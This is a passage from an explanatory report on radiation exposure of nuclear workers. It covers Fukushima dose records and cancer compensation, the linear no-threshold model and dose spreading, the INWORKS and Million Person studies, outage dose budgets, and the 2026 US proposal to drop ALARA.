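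The last check could catch someone who left a dosimeter in a low-radiation area, but not someone who used a lead cover like Build-Up's, which lowered the reading by only about 30%. A 2012 instruction to record the higher of the alarm dosimeter and glass badge readings is a better safeguard against covers, as long as the worker does not cover both devices. The ministry also called for protective suits with a transparent chest pocket, so that anyone could see whether a dosimeter was covered.

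The guidelines also set a collective dose threshold that triggers planning and reporting but does not cap the dose. If the planned collective dose for a job may exceed 1 person-Sv, TEPCO or the primary contractor must submit a plan to the labour inspectorate at least 14 days before the job starts. The plan must estimate the collective dose with and without measures such as shielding and remote control, and the company must later compare the estimate with the actual dose. Hiring more workers does not avoid this rule, but dividing the job into smaller contracts might. The guidelines partly address this by having TEPCO plan dose reduction jointly for small jobs in the same building.

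### Compensation for cancer

Workers who develop cancer can claim through Japan's industrial accident insurance. A committee of experts in medicine, epidemiology and radiation protection examines each claim, and the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (MHLW) decides. MHLW reports that by October 2025 it had made the following awards to people who had worked at Fukushima Daiichi after the accident.

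| Disease | Awards | Dates | Minimum dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia | 8 | October 2015 to October 2025 | 5 mSv for each year from first exposure to diagnosis |
| Thyroid cancer | 2 | December 2016, December 2018 | 100 mSv |
| Lung cancer | 2 | August 2018, March 2024 | 100 mSv |
| Cancer of the pharynx | 2 | September 2021 | 100 mSv |
| Colon cancer | 2 | July and October 2025 | 100 mSv |

The ministry also reports an award in December 2022 for polycythaemia vera, a blood disease related to leukaemia. This award may already be counted among the eight for leukaemia, so the total is 16 or 17. The first lung cancer award was also the first for a worker who had died.

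Leukaemia must appear at least a year after the first exposure. A worker diagnosed four years after starting would need a dose of at least 20 mSv to qualify. For the other cancers, the minimum interval is five years, and the committee also considers other causes, such as smoking for lung cancer and obesity for colon cancer.

The ministry states that it awards compensation by applying its criteria, and that an award does not imply a scientifically proven link between radiation and the disease. The number of awards also cannot be used to check the estimate of about 44 expected deaths from the collective dose at the plant, because many of those cancers would not have appeared yet and some of the people who received compensation would have fallen ill anyway.

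Under LNT, the chance that radiation caused a particular cancer depends on how large the added risk is beside the ordinary one. If *r* is the added risk and *b* the risk without the job, the share of cancers due to the job is

*r* / (*r* + *b*).

The 1981 US estimate puts *b* at about a quarter. For the hypothetical steam generator repair used earlier, the results are as follows.

| Workers | Dose each | Added risk per worker | Share of their cancers due to the job |
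|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 mSv | 1 in 20 | about 1 in 6 |
| 53 | just under 20 mSv | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 250 |
| 1,000 | 2 mSv | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 2,500 |

These shares are somewhat too low, because the added risk includes only fatal cancers and the ordinary risk includes all cancers, but that hardly affects the comparison between the two larger crews. With 1,000 workers instead of 53, the expected number of deaths from the job nearly doubles, while the chance that the job caused any one worker's cancer falls by about 90%.

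Spreading the dose can also put workers below the compensation threshold. Suppose one of the 53 develops leukaemia three years after the repair and has no other recorded dose. That worker's dose of nearly 20 mSv would exceed the 15 mSv minimum. None of the thousand workers with 2 mSv could qualify, because the minimum is 5 mSv even after one year.

The 100 mSv minimum for the other cancers equals Japan's five-year dose limit. A worker who stays within TEPCO's yearly target would need at least five years to reach it, although doses from other plants can also count towards a claim.

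Hiding a dose may keep a worker employed for longer, but it can also defeat a later compensation claim. If a worker received 20 mSv with the dosimeter always under a cover like Build-Up's, it would show about 14 mSv. If the worker was diagnosed with leukaemia three years later and no other reading was available to correct the record, the recorded dose would be 1 mSv short of the compensation criterion.

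## Cancer studies of nuclear workers and whether dividing a dose reduces harm

Both the figure of 44 expected deaths at Fukushima Daiichi and the objection that dose spreading leaves the total harm unchanged depend on the linear no-threshold (LNT) model. If the true relation between dose and cancer has another shape, dividing a job among more workers could prevent some or all of the cancers, or cause more.

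### Three possible curves

Suppose a job involves 1,000 mSv, and a plant can give all of it to one worker or 10 mSv to each of 100 workers. The table compares expected cancer deaths under three curves and excludes the entry overhead.

| Relation between dose and risk | One worker, 1,000 mSv | 100 workers, 10 mSv each |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: 5% per Sv | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Linear plus squared: 5% per Sv plus 5% per Sv² | 0.10 | 0.0505 |
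| Threshold: nothing up to 100 mSv, then 5% per Sv on the excess | 0.045 | 0 |

The squared term in the second row is large enough to double the risk at 1,000 mSv. This roughly matches the ICRP's assumption that small or slow doses do half as much damage per unit as one large burst. In general, if a dose *D* carries a risk of *αD* + *βD*², then *n* workers who share it equally have a combined risk of

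*n* × [*α*(*D*/*n*) + *β*(*D*/*n*)²] = *αD* + *βD*²/*n*.

Splitting the dose does not change the linear part but divides the squared part by the number of workers. With 20 workers, the squared part falls from 0.05 to 0.0025, so hiring more would reduce the harm only slightly.

Even on a curve that favours splitting, a plant can divide the work among too many people, because each entry adds some overhead dose. If that overhead is 1 mSv, as in the earlier steam generator example, every extra worker slightly raises the linear part of the expected deaths while the squared part shrinks. Expected deaths are lowest, at about 0.053, with about 32 workers receiving 32 mSv each. With 1,000 workers, they rise back to 0.10, the same as for a single worker.

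### When the same people come back

These comparisons assume that each worker receives no other dose. Suppose the same 100 people do twenty such jobs over ten years and receive a total of 200 mSv each. Under LNT, the expected number of deaths is 1.0, whether the plant uses the same 100 people or 2,000 different ones. With a threshold of 100 mSv on lifetime dose, the 2,000 people would be unharmed, but 0.5 deaths would be expected among the 100 returning workers.

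If the body fully repairs the damage between visits, each visit counts as a separate 10 mSv dose, and the 100 returning workers are safe too. A threshold therefore protects returning workers only if it applies to each short exposure or exceeds the dose they accumulate over a career. In the first five years after the Fukushima accident, hundreds of workers accumulated more than 75 mSv.

### The International Nuclear Workers Study

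Researchers once had to estimate the risk of small doses mainly from atomic bomb survivors, who received their doses in an instant. Studies of nuclear workers test that risk more directly. *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023) reports on INWORKS, a study that followed 309,932 workers in France, Britain and the United States for an average of about 35 years. It covers 10.7 million person-years and 28,089 deaths from solid cancers, meaning all cancers except those of the blood and lymph. The researchers compared workers of the same country, sex, age and social class who had different dosimeter records. They ignored doses from the last ten years because cancer takes time to develop.

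The researchers measured dose in grays (Gy), the energy absorbed without weighting for harm. For the gamma rays that account for most of these workers' external dose, 1 mGy is about 1 mSv. The death rate from solid cancers rose by 52% per gray, with a 90% confidence interval of 27% to 77%. Workers with a recorded dose had received 20.9 mGy on average, which implies an increase of about 1%, or roughly 300 of the 28,089 deaths.

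About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers, so an increase of 52% per gray adds about 10 percentage points to that risk, twice the ICRP's 5% per sievert. Amy Berrington, an epidemiologist at the Institute of Cancer Research in London, similarly said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at risk of cancer death* that 1,000 people exposed to 100 mSv could have 10 extra cancer deaths instead of 5, on top of more than 200 from other causes. Doubling the coefficient would double the expected deaths for every crew size in the earlier examples.

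INWORKS also found no sign that slow exposure is less harmful per unit of dose. CNSC's *INWORKS*, a page from Canada's nuclear regulator, puts the increase among the atomic bomb survivors at 44% per gray, slightly below the workers' 52% and statistically compatible with it. If the usual downward adjustment for slow exposure is wrong, the squared term must be small. Replacing one heavily exposed worker with a few dozen others would then still prevent radiation sickness but hardly change the number of cancers.

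### What happens at low doses

A worker's share of one job is usually far below 100 mSv, so the estimates for low doses matter most here. Richardson and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the lower doses.

| Cumulative dose included | Increase in solid cancer deaths per Gy | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All doses | 52% | 27% to 77% |
| 0–400 mGy | 63% | 34% to 92% |
| 0–200 mGy | 97% | 55% to 139% |
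| 0–100 mGy | 112% | 45% to 180% |
| 0–50 mGy | 138% | 20% to 260% |
| 0–20 mGy | 130% | −133% to 406% |

Below 20 mGy, the interval is so wide that it includes a large benefit, no effect and a large harm, so INWORKS cannot show whether a single share of 10 mSv is dangerous. It does provide evidence of harm among workers with total doses of up to 50 mGy, which someone can easily reach by returning for a few shutdowns.

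The slope also seems to be steeper at lower doses. If that is real, spreading a dose does more harm than LNT implies. Expected deaths would rise from about 0.10 for one worker with 1,000 mGy, at 52% per gray, to about 0.22 for 100 workers with 10 mGy each, at 112% per gray. I would not put much weight on this calculation.

The confidence intervals overlap, the formal tests for a bend in the curve were weak, and people who stay in a job long enough to build up a high dose tend to be healthier than those who leave.

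### Criticisms of INWORKS

Richard Wakeford, an epidemiologist at the University of Manchester who reviewed the paper for the *BMJ*, raised the most serious difficulty, which is that the results differed widely by hiring date. The increase was only 20% per gray among workers hired before 1958, with an interval that included zero, but 122% among those hired later. Wakeford told the Science Media Centre that the cause might be inaccurate early dose records, unrecorded types of radiation or something unrelated to radiation. He argued that the size of the risk remains uncertain until somebody explains the gap.

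Richardson, Laurier and colleagues (2025), in *Worker studies and their interpretation*, replied that poor early records should also have distorted the leukaemia results, but these varied little with the date of hiring. They thought smoking was a more likely explanation. Earlier generations smoked more and had more cancer to begin with, so the same dose might add a smaller percentage to their risk. They had no individual smoking histories to test this and were still investigating.

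Smoking could also distort the main result if workers with higher doses smoked more. The 2023 paper reports two indirect checks for this. When lung cancer was excluded, the increase was still 46% per gray. Deaths from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which smoking causes but low doses of radiation are not known to cause, showed little relation to dose. A similar check for asbestos excluded both lung cancer and cancer of the lining of the lung, and the increase was 43% per gray.

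Which workers INWORKS studied also matters for dose spreading. It includes only people who worked in the industry for at least a year, which excludes a jumper hired for two weeks at San Onofre. Its American workers came from government nuclear sites and a naval shipyard. Its French workers came from the records of three large employers, so the study probably includes few of the contract workers who received most of the dose at French power reactors.

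### The Million Person Study

The US Million Person Study covers a group closer to the temporary workers discussed here. In *Mortality from leukemia, cancer and heart disease* (2022), Boice, Cohen and colleagues followed 135,193 nuclear power plant workers who were first monitored between 1957 and 1984, the period of the large steam generator repairs. The researchers identified these workers partly through the same federal dose register that Brooks had used to count transient workers, and looked for each person's doses from every employer.

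The results for solid cancers differ from those of INWORKS. The next table puts the main figures on the same scale, with a 90% interval for INWORKS and 95% intervals for the others.

| Group | People | Increase in solid cancer deaths per 100 mGy |
|---|---|---|
| INWORKS | 309,932 | 5.2% (2.7% to 7.7%) |
| US nuclear power plant workers | 135,193 | 1% (−3% to 5%) |
| US industrial radiographers | 123,401 | 6% (2% to 10%) |
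| US industrial radiographers, without lung cancer and mesothelioma | 123,401 | 2% (−3% to 7%) |

The power plant result is compatible with no effect, but its interval also overlaps the INWORKS interval. Leukaemia deaths rose by 15% per 100 mGy, with a 90% interval that just reached zero. Boice and colleagues concluded that prolonged exposure had increased the risk.

*Mortality among U.S. Industrial Radiographers Exposed to Ionizing Radiation, 1969-2019* (2026) gives the figures for radiographers, who use radioactive sources to inspect welds and metal parts. Deaths from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, used as a check for smoking, rose with dose by 19% per 100 mGy, so smoking probably explains part of the apparent effect on lung cancer. Leukaemia rose by 45%, with an interval of 5% to 85%. Early and later radiographers had almost the same increase in solid cancers, unlike the early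 and later workers in INWORKS.

In *The U.S. Million Person Study of Low-Dose-Rate Health Effects*, Daur (2025) reviewed findings from about 600,000 people and described the evidence on solid cancers as inconsistent, partly because of smoking and asbestos. The study had found a risk of leukaemia and an apparent link with Parkinson's disease. Budget cuts have delayed the plan to combine all the groups, which Daur estimated would take three to five years with proper funding and 10 to 15 without it. By September 2026 the researchers had not published a combined risk estimate, according to nuclear-news' *US Million Person Study on low dose rate exposures to radiation* (2026). The combined study will include workers from Hanford and Savannah River, which INWORKS also covers, so the two studies will not be fully independent.

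### The case against LNT

Critics of LNT argue that living cells repair radiation damage, and that a slow dose gives them time to do so. In *How to lie about radiation* (Works in Progress, June 2026), Alex Chalmers and Ben Southwood compare radiation to drinking, where a beer every night for a year does much less harm than 365 beers at once. They are unconvinced by the studies that report harm from slow exposure, and argue that regulation based on those studies has made nuclear power needlessly expensive.

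Some of the worker data support them. The power plant workers show no clear increase in solid cancers. At Mayak, a Soviet plutonium plant where many workers received high doses over long periods, the increase per gray was three to four times lower than in INWORKS, although the early dose records there are very uncertain.

Chalmers and Southwood also point to Taiwan, where builders in the early 1980s unknowingly used steel contaminated with radioactive cobalt. More than 10,000 people occupied the buildings over two decades and received an average of 400 mSv. LNT would predict about 200 extra cancer deaths among them, enough in principle to detect, though many would come decades later. But doses varied widely. Most apartments gave their residents less than 10 mSv a year and a few gave nearly 1,000, so any test depends on reconstructing who lived where and for how long.

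The beer comparison concerns one person's dose spread over time, whereas a plant that brings in more workers spreads the dose over people. If slow exposure is harmless, the plant could in principle have one worker do the job in short stints over many months. Steam generator work is also a poor example of slow exposure, because a jumper may receive 10 mSv within minutes, a small dose at a high rate. INWORKS and the Million Person Study used annual doses, so they could not distinguish such a burst from the same dose spread over a year.

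### Why regulators keep it

In May 2025 President Trump issued an executive order in which he declared that the LNT model lacked a sound scientific basis and told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider it. Zhang (2026) reported in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* that the NRC kept the model but proposed dropping ALARA.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission conceded much of the critics' case, accepting that DNA repair and adaptive responses in cells complicate a straight-line relationship between dose and risk, and that the margin of error at low doses includes zero effect. But it found that "no consensus-supported, regulation-ready alternative model" existed. In 2021 it had rejected three petitions to abandon the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, which argued in part that low doses are beneficial. It did so because no national or international advisory body supported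 that idea as a basis for regulation.

NRC staff argued in 2012 that a threshold could exist only if repair were totally effective at low doses, or if a single track of radiation through a cell could do no harm. Repair that works most of the time reduces the risk per unit of dose but does not eliminate it.

The NRC also cited a 2020 analysis of studies at doses of 10 rem or less, which suggested that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem (10 mSv). With a threshold that low, dose spreading as plants have practised it would prevent little harm. The power plant workers in the Million Person Study had accumulated an average of 43.7 mGy to the colon, more than four times that level. Keeping everyone at San Onofre to 10 mSv would have taken at least 3,500 people, and if the threshold applied to lifetime dose, none of them could have done such work again.

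So low a threshold will be hard to find or exclude by studying people. Suppose researchers knew that exactly 20% of workers would die of cancer without radiation. Among *N* workers with 10 mSv each, LNT predicts 0.0005 × *N* extra deaths, but the number of other cancer deaths varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.4 × √*N*. The extra deaths reach two standard deviations only when *N* is about 2.6 million. At 100 mSv each, about 26,000 workers would be enough.

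A plant cannot assume, on present evidence, that dividing a job among more workers makes it harmless. The worker studies are consistent with a lower risk than the linear no-threshold (LNT) model implies, especially for solid cancers, but they give little support to a threshold high enough to cover the doses that returning workers accumulate.

### Proper and improper uses of collective dose

The ICRP warns against multiplying tiny doses by huge populations to predict deaths. If 100 million people each received 0.01 mSv, the collective dose would be 1,000 person-Sv, more than the 889 person-Sv that all workers at Fukushima Daiichi received up to March 2026. Assuming a 5% risk of death per sievert, the calculation gives 50 deaths. But each person's dose is thousands of times smaller than those at which any study has found an effect, and a small error in the assumed risk, repeated 100 million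 times, could account for the entire result. The total also doesn't show who received the dose or when.

Adding up the doses of workers on one job is a different use of collective dose. Dosimeters measure each person's dose, the group is known, and many of its members accumulate tens of millisieverts over several jobs. Planners mostly need to compare ways of doing the work, which does not require predicting deaths. Hoenes and colleagues, for example, expected a lower collective dose from replacing a steam generator than from fitting new tubes inside the old one. If individual doses are similar in both cases, replacement is better whether the true risk is 2%, 5% or 10% per sievert.

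The comparison is less reliable when individual doses differ greatly. Under LNT, the crew of 1,000 in the earlier steam generator example, with 2 mSv each, would suffer nearly twice the harm of the crew of 53. If there were a threshold of 10 mSv and the workers had no other exposure, the crew of 1,000 would suffer no harm.

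## Cutting the total: collective dose targets and work planning at power reactors

Planners at nuclear plants also set budgets for collective dose, commonly one for each refuelling shutdown, or outage. Adding workers can bring a job within the individual limits, but it does not reduce the collective dose counted against the budget.

The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Work Management to Optimise Occupational Radiological Protection at Nuclear Power Plants* (2009) describes how plants set these budgets and reduce the doses they cover. Its examples come from members of the Information System on Occupational Exposure (ISOE), a database and network that the agency runs with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

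### Building an outage budget

For each task, a planner multiplies the dose rate at the workplace by the person-hours needed, then adds up the results. The hours usually come from earlier outages or similar plants, and the dose rates from measurements. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Task | Dose rate (mSv an hour) | Person-hours | Estimated dose (person-mSv) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding, insulation and shielding | 0.2 | 300 | 60 |
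| Steam generator inspection and plugging | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Valve maintenance | 0.1 | 1,500 | 150 |
| Opening, refuelling and closing the reactor | 0.05 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Other work | 0.01 | 9,000 | 90 |
| Whole outage | | 12,820 | 500 (0.5 person-Sv) |

Before accepting the total as a target, the plant looks for ways to reduce the larger entries. At EDF, a job expected to involve less than 1 person-mSv only has to follow the standard rules. Above 20 person-mSv, the radiation protection department must compare several ways of protecting the workers, and the plant's ALARA committee must accept the analysis. A high dose rate can also trigger this review.

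During the outage, electronic dosimeters show how much of the budget each job has used. EDF prints a bar code on each job's work permit, so the computer assigns a worker's dose to the right job when the worker leaves. Managers compare the running total with the forecast at a daily meeting.

Suppose the valve job is half finished and has used 105 person-mSv instead of the expected 75. If the crew has worked the planned 750 hours, the dose rate must be 0.14 mSv an hour instead of 0.1, and the plant can flush or shield the pipes. If the dose rate is as expected, the crew must have taken 1,050 hours, which suggests a problem with tools, access or training. South Korea's nuclear operator also reviews a job afterwards if the dose exceeded the estimate by 25%.

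These reviews can reduce both individual and collective doses. In 2003 the Forsmark plant in Sweden planned to modify equipment inside a reactor vessel. Early estimates were a collective dose of 250 person-mSv and individual doses of nearly 20 mSv for several workers. The plant's safety committee required a series of checkpoints, including a test of the contractor's tools before delivery and a measurement of the dose rate once the shielding was in place. Planners revised the work at each checkpoint. The final collective dose was 165.5 person-mSv, and the highest individual dose was 10.3 mSv.

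### Lowering the dose rate

A lower dose rate reduces both the dose from the work itself and the entry overhead. In the earlier steam generator example, halving all the dose rates would reduce the crew from 53 people at 20 mSv each to 26, and the collective dose from 1,053 to 513 mSv.

Much of the radiation comes from corroded metal. Tiny amounts enter the reactor water, become radioactive in the core and settle inside pipes and equipment. Cobalt-60, which forms from ordinary cobalt, is a major source of workers' doses. Adding zinc to the water creates a fine film on metal surfaces, so less cobalt settles there. After eight months of zinc injection at Tsuruga 2 in Japan, dose rates on the main pipes and equipment were 20–30% lower than at the previous outage.

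Chemical decontamination dissolves the deposits that have already formed. At Hamaoka 3, also in Japan, it halved the dose rate in the drywell, the space around the reactor vessel, and saved 280 person-mSv during the inspection that followed. It also left about 2.4 cubic metres of radioactive resin and filters.

Plants can remove some of the cobalt at its source by replacing Stellite, a hard cobalt alloy used in valves and other parts that wear. The designers of Germany's Konvoi reactors replaced most of the Stellite inside the reactor vessel. The Nuclear Energy Agency reports that this significantly reduced dose rates in the coolant pipes, but gives no separate figure for the effect.

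Shielding lowers the dose rate without removing the radioactive material. Permanent lead shielding at Cofrentes in Spain reduced the dose rate at one point from 2.86 to 0.36 mSv an hour, and at another from 0.7 to 0.42. Temporary shielding reduces the total dose less because workers receive a dose every time they install and remove it. The Beznau plant in Switzerland used to install about 80 tonnes of lead in each outage. It later shielded only the areas where people would be working and halved the amount of lead, without increasing the collective dose from maintenance.

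Dose records show that a team used to high dose rates tends to stay in an area longer than necessary once the rate falls, which can cancel part of the benefit of the lower rate. The agency therefore recommends giving workers a new dose estimate before each job.

### Fewer hours and smaller crews

Robots now inspect steam generator tubes and do other high-dose jobs, but the agency's best measured example of remote equipment is a camera system. At Yonggwang in South Korea, about 15 people used screens to supervise the removal of reactor parts instead of standing nearby. This and better use of working time saved 25.6 person-mSv, or 16% of the dose.

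Rehearsal on a full-scale model also saves time. At a French training centre run by EDF and the reactor manufacturer Areva, practice reduced the time a jumper needed to plug tubes in the channel head from 45 seconds to 20. At 100 mSv an hour, that would reduce the dose per entry from 1.25 mSv to about 0.56 mSv. The improvement was unusually large. The studies the agency cites found savings of up to 40%.

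The agency recommends the smallest crew that can do the work on schedule. Doubling a crew shortens a job by less than half, so the total hours worked rise. Replacing workers partway through adds entry overhead, so the agency advises plants to change crews only to keep individual doses down or because of conditions such as heat.

San Onofre shows how much experienced workers can help. Workers who replaced heater sleeves in a pressure vessel at Unit 3 in 2004 received a collective dose of 645 person-mSv. The expected dose for similar work at Unit 2, where most of the welders had already done such a repair at another plant, was about 300 person-mSv. Better tools, mock-up training and planning also contributed, so the agency could not attribute the whole difference to experience. The plant was no longer relying on recruits with a day's training, as it had in 1980.

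Doing the work properly the first time may save even more. A 1994 analysis that the agency cites found that mishaps and poor working conditions could account for 20–30% of the collective dose from routine maintenance and repairs after incidents. In an outage with a 500 person-mSv budget, that would be 100 to 150 person-mSv.

### The record since the early 1980s

The United States has the longest detailed record. The table uses annual exposure reports from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and counts workers once for each plant where they received a measurable dose.

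| Year | Collective dose per reactor (person-rem) | Workers with a measurable dose per reactor | Average measurable dose (rem) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 593 | 956 | 0.62 |
| 1983 | 753 | 1,141 | 0.66 |
| 1995 | 199 | 803 | 0.25 |
| 2024 | 53 | fewer than 640 | more than 0.08 |

The last two entries for 2024 are bounds. They are based on the 59,338 workers with a measurable dose at all types of NRC licensee, including radiography firms, so the number at reactors must be lower.

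According to NRC data, the collective dose per reactor rose in the 1970s while the average individual dose stayed about the same. Dose spreading could explain part of that pattern, but spreading the dose over more people could not have produced the later decline. Between 1983 and 1995, the number of exposed workers per reactor fell by 30% and their average dose by 62%, so the collective dose per reactor fell by 74%.

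The dose per reactor then fell to about 117 person-rem in 2002 and 53 in 2024, 93% below the 1983 level. But plants still depended on a mobile workforce. The NRC's annual reports list 24,352 people who worked for two or more licensees in 2002 and 22,509 whom two or more licensees monitored in 2024. Both counts include licensees other than reactors.

ISOE began in 1992, so it has no comparable worldwide figure for the early 1980s. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Occupational Exposures at Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) gives an average collective dose of 0.49 person-Sv (49 person-rem) for operating reactors in 2022. The average was 0.47 in 2020 and 0.51 in 2021, so the worldwide decline seems to have stalled for now. ISOE (2025) has since published reports for 2024 from 12 of its 31 countries, too few for a new worldwide average.

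The average varies widely by type of reactor. Pressurised-water reactors of Western design averaged 0.41 person-Sv in 2022, boiling-water reactors 0.65 and pressurised heavy-water reactors 1.29. The last figure was high mainly because Canadian plants were replacing reactor parts and doing other major maintenance. The Nuclear Energy Agency warns against using such averages to judge how well a country protects its workers.

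### What caused the fall

The Nuclear Energy Agency attributes lower collective doses at power reactors to regulation, new technology, changes to plant design, better water chemistry, management support and the exchange of experience between plants. Nobody has separated the effects of these factors across the industry. *Work Management in the Nuclear Power Industry*, the agency's first manual on the subject, reports that a 1992 workshop of radiation protection specialists called for more work on measuring them.

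Individual plants often changed several things at once. Quad Cities 1 in Illinois reduced its outage dose from 8.6 person-Sv in 2002 to 1.9 in 2007. During those years it decontaminated pipes, replaced turbine blades containing Stellite, fixed a vibration problem that was causing equipment failures and gave workers daily dose goals. Part of the improvement was a recovery from 2002, when problems with water chemistry and equipment had made the dose unusually high.

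Japan provides some evidence that the amount of maintenance affects collective dose. Its average dose per reactor had not fallen since the early 1990s, while the American average had fallen considerably. Japanese specialists who investigated found that their reactors could run for no more than 13 months between inspections and that their outages were about twice as long as those in other countries. Workers at a plant with good shielding and skilled crews can still receive a high collective dose if they have to open equipment more often. Less frequent inspection reduces dose only if the equipment remains reliable, since a breakdown can lead to an unplanned shutdown and more exposure.

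### Putting a price on avoided dose

To decide whether a measure costs too much to be reasonable under ALARA, many plants use an alpha value (*α*), a reference amount of money per unit of collective dose avoided. A measure that avoids *S* units is worthwhile when it costs less than *α* × *S*.

The decontamination at Hamaoka 3 saved 280 person-mSv (28 person-rem). At the US value of $5,200 per person-rem, that saving would justify spending up to about $146,000, and more if dose rates stayed low in later outages. At the $1,000 per person-rem that Baum and Dionne cited in 1983, it would justify only $28,000. The Nuclear Energy Agency advises plants to weigh the result of this calculation alongside other considerations, such as the distribution of individual doses.

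If an operator uses a single dollar value per millisievert avoided, every millisievert counts the same, whoever would have received it. An operator that also wants to protect the most exposed workers can use a value that rises with individual dose. Suppose each millisievert avoided is worth $500 for the first 10 mSv a worker receives in a year, and $2,000 above that. Cutting ten workers' annual doses from 20 to 10 mSv is then worth $200,000. Cutting a hundred workers' doses from 2 to 1 mSv saves the same 100 person-mSv but is worth $50,000.

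A rising value can also justify dose spreading. On this scale, 20 mSv to one worker counts as a cost of $25,000, while 10 mSv to each of two workers counts as $10,000 in total. The two workers could receive 13.75 mSv each, or 27.5 mSv together, before the cost of sharing the job matched the cost of giving it to one person. A steeper scale can justify a larger increase in collective dose for the sake of a fairer distribution.

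### Why a target is weaker than a limit

The operator usually sets its own collective dose target, and a high dose estimate makes the target easy to meet. Before replacing the internal parts of a reactor at Ikata in Japan in 2004, planners expected 1.8 person-Sv. The actual dose was 0.14 person-Sv, so the crew could have received ten times as much and still met the target. Shielding and remote work helped, but the container for the old parts gave off only a third of the radiation assumed in its design. When the plant replaced the same parts in its second reactor, planners used this experience to set a target of 0.28 person-Sv, and the actual dose was 0.21.

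A plant can also continue work after exceeding its collective dose target, much as San Onofre kept bringing in jumpers after exceeding its forecast. EDF's rules for individual dose are much stricter. A worker who reaches 18 mSv in twelve months must stop work in the controlled area until specialists have assessed the likely future dose and the employer has given specific permission to continue.

Some operators set financial penalties for exceeding the collective target. At Krško in Slovenia, a contractor that exceeds the planned dose by 10 person-mSv can owe the plant €10,000, plus €5,000 for each further 5 person-mSv. That is €1,000 per person-mSv, roughly twice the US value of avoided dose, ignoring exchange rates and inflation. The penalty gives the contractor a reason to shorten the work and avoid unnecessary crew changes, but also to argue for a higher estimate beforehand or, as at Fukushima,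 to hide dose.

A French decree of 2003 required both collective and individual dose objectives for each job in a controlled area, but by 2018 employers needed a numerical target only for individual doses.

In the United States, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, asks each plant what collective dose it expects to achieve and averages the answers. The companies' chief nuclear officers then set five-year goals, and plants that miss them lose points in the institute's performance index. These goals are not legally binding, and the NRC now plans to drop ALARA from its regulations.

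## The 2026 US proposal to drop ALARA and extend individual limits

On 1 July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to delete ALARA, the main legal duty in the United States that bears on a plant's collective dose. The proposal would also let a plant give a worker up to 10 rem (100 mSv) in one year, twice the ordinary limit. The higher limit could slightly reduce collective dose because plants would have less need to spread dose across workers, but removing ALARA would leave them with less legal reason to reduce it.

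### From executive order to proposed rule

President Trump's executive order of May 2025 set a goal of expanding US nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. The order also told the NRC to reconsider LNT and ALARA, and to consider "determinate" limits. In a system based only on such limits, an inspector would mostly check that doses were below a fixed number. The NRC decided against such a system because there is no agreed dose threshold for cancer. It kept the ordinary limit of 5 rem a year and proposed new rules for doses above and below it.

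The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on 15 July. More than 550 people joined a public meeting on 10 August, according to Nuclear News' *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), and the staff ran out of time to answer their questions. The NRC had refused several requests for a longer comment period, saying that a delay would make it harder to carry out the executive order on time. Comments closed on 31 August. McDermott reported that in July the NRC expected to finish the rule within months, but no final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA.

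The change would affect more than power reactors. Many states regulate hospitals, radiographers and other users of radioactive material under agreements with the NRC, and those states would also have to remove ALARA from their own rules.

### A duty to stay within the limits

In place of ALARA, the proposed text would require plants to use procedures, engineering controls and a "graded approach to dose management" to keep doses within the limits. This would change what a plant has to achieve, because it would only have to keep each worker within the limit, however many workers there are. In the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, played down the removal of ALARA, saying that the agency had eliminated a reference to a specific term.

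Under the graded approach, particular measures apply once a worker's expected dose passes a fixed level. The NRC gives three examples.

| Expected dose in a year | What follows |
|---|---|
| Above 100 mrem (1 mSv) | The plant must train the worker in radiation safety |
| Above 500 mrem (5 mSv) | The plant must monitor the worker's own dose |
| Above 5 rem (50 mSv) | The plant may use one of two procedures for exceeding the annual limit |

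The first two duties already exist. The examples include no further step between 500 mrem and 5 rem, although the NRC plans to issue guidance with additional measures, such as shielding and more detailed work planning.

Each step depends on one person's dose, so spreading the dose across more workers can keep each of them below the step. A worker who expects 900 mrem in a year needs training and monitoring. If ten workers expect 90 mrem each, none reaches either step, though the total dose is the same. Steam generator work would still require monitoring, because the NRC separately requires it for anyone who enters a high radiation area.

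The NRC says it still accepts optimisation, the international counterpart of ALARA, which covers how many people are exposed as well as their doses. But it treats compliance with its regulations as enough to satisfy this principle, even though none of the three steps depends on how many people a plant exposes.

Elsewhere in the proposal, when discussing requests for higher public dose limits outside a plant's site, the NRC notes that a given dose can do more harm if a larger population receives it. Its main method for managing public doses is nevertheless based on individual doses, and a plant would not have to analyse projected doses below 25 mrem a year. If a thousand people received 24 mrem each, the plant could ignore their collective dose of 24 person-rem. It would, however, have to consider whether reducing a single person's dose of 25 mrem was worth the cost, although the collective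 dose would be only 0.025 person-rem.

When the NRC defended ALARA in 2021, it explained that a plant complied if it took reasonable measures to track exposure and, if necessary, reduce it, even if it had not tried every possible method. But ALARA gave the NRC grounds to object when a plant met the individual limits just by using more workers, a practice the NRC's 1981 guide had said was not ALARA.

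Plants could keep their present programmes, and the NRC expects industry practice and the remaining standards to keep doses low. Nieh does not expect major changes at existing large reactors. He thinks the proposal will mainly benefit companies developing new, smaller reactors, because they could design them faster if they knew exactly what the rules required. These companies have no long record of outage doses for comparison, so the loss of ALARA may matter more at their reactors.

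### The $5,200 test

The NRC plans to issue guidance that would let plants compare the cost of a protective measure with a value of $5,200 for each person-rem the measure avoids. The agency derives this figure by multiplying the value of avoiding one death by the risk of fatal cancer from 1 rem. Elsewhere in the proposal, the agency uses a risk of 5 in 10,000 per rem, which would put the value of avoiding one death at about $10 million.

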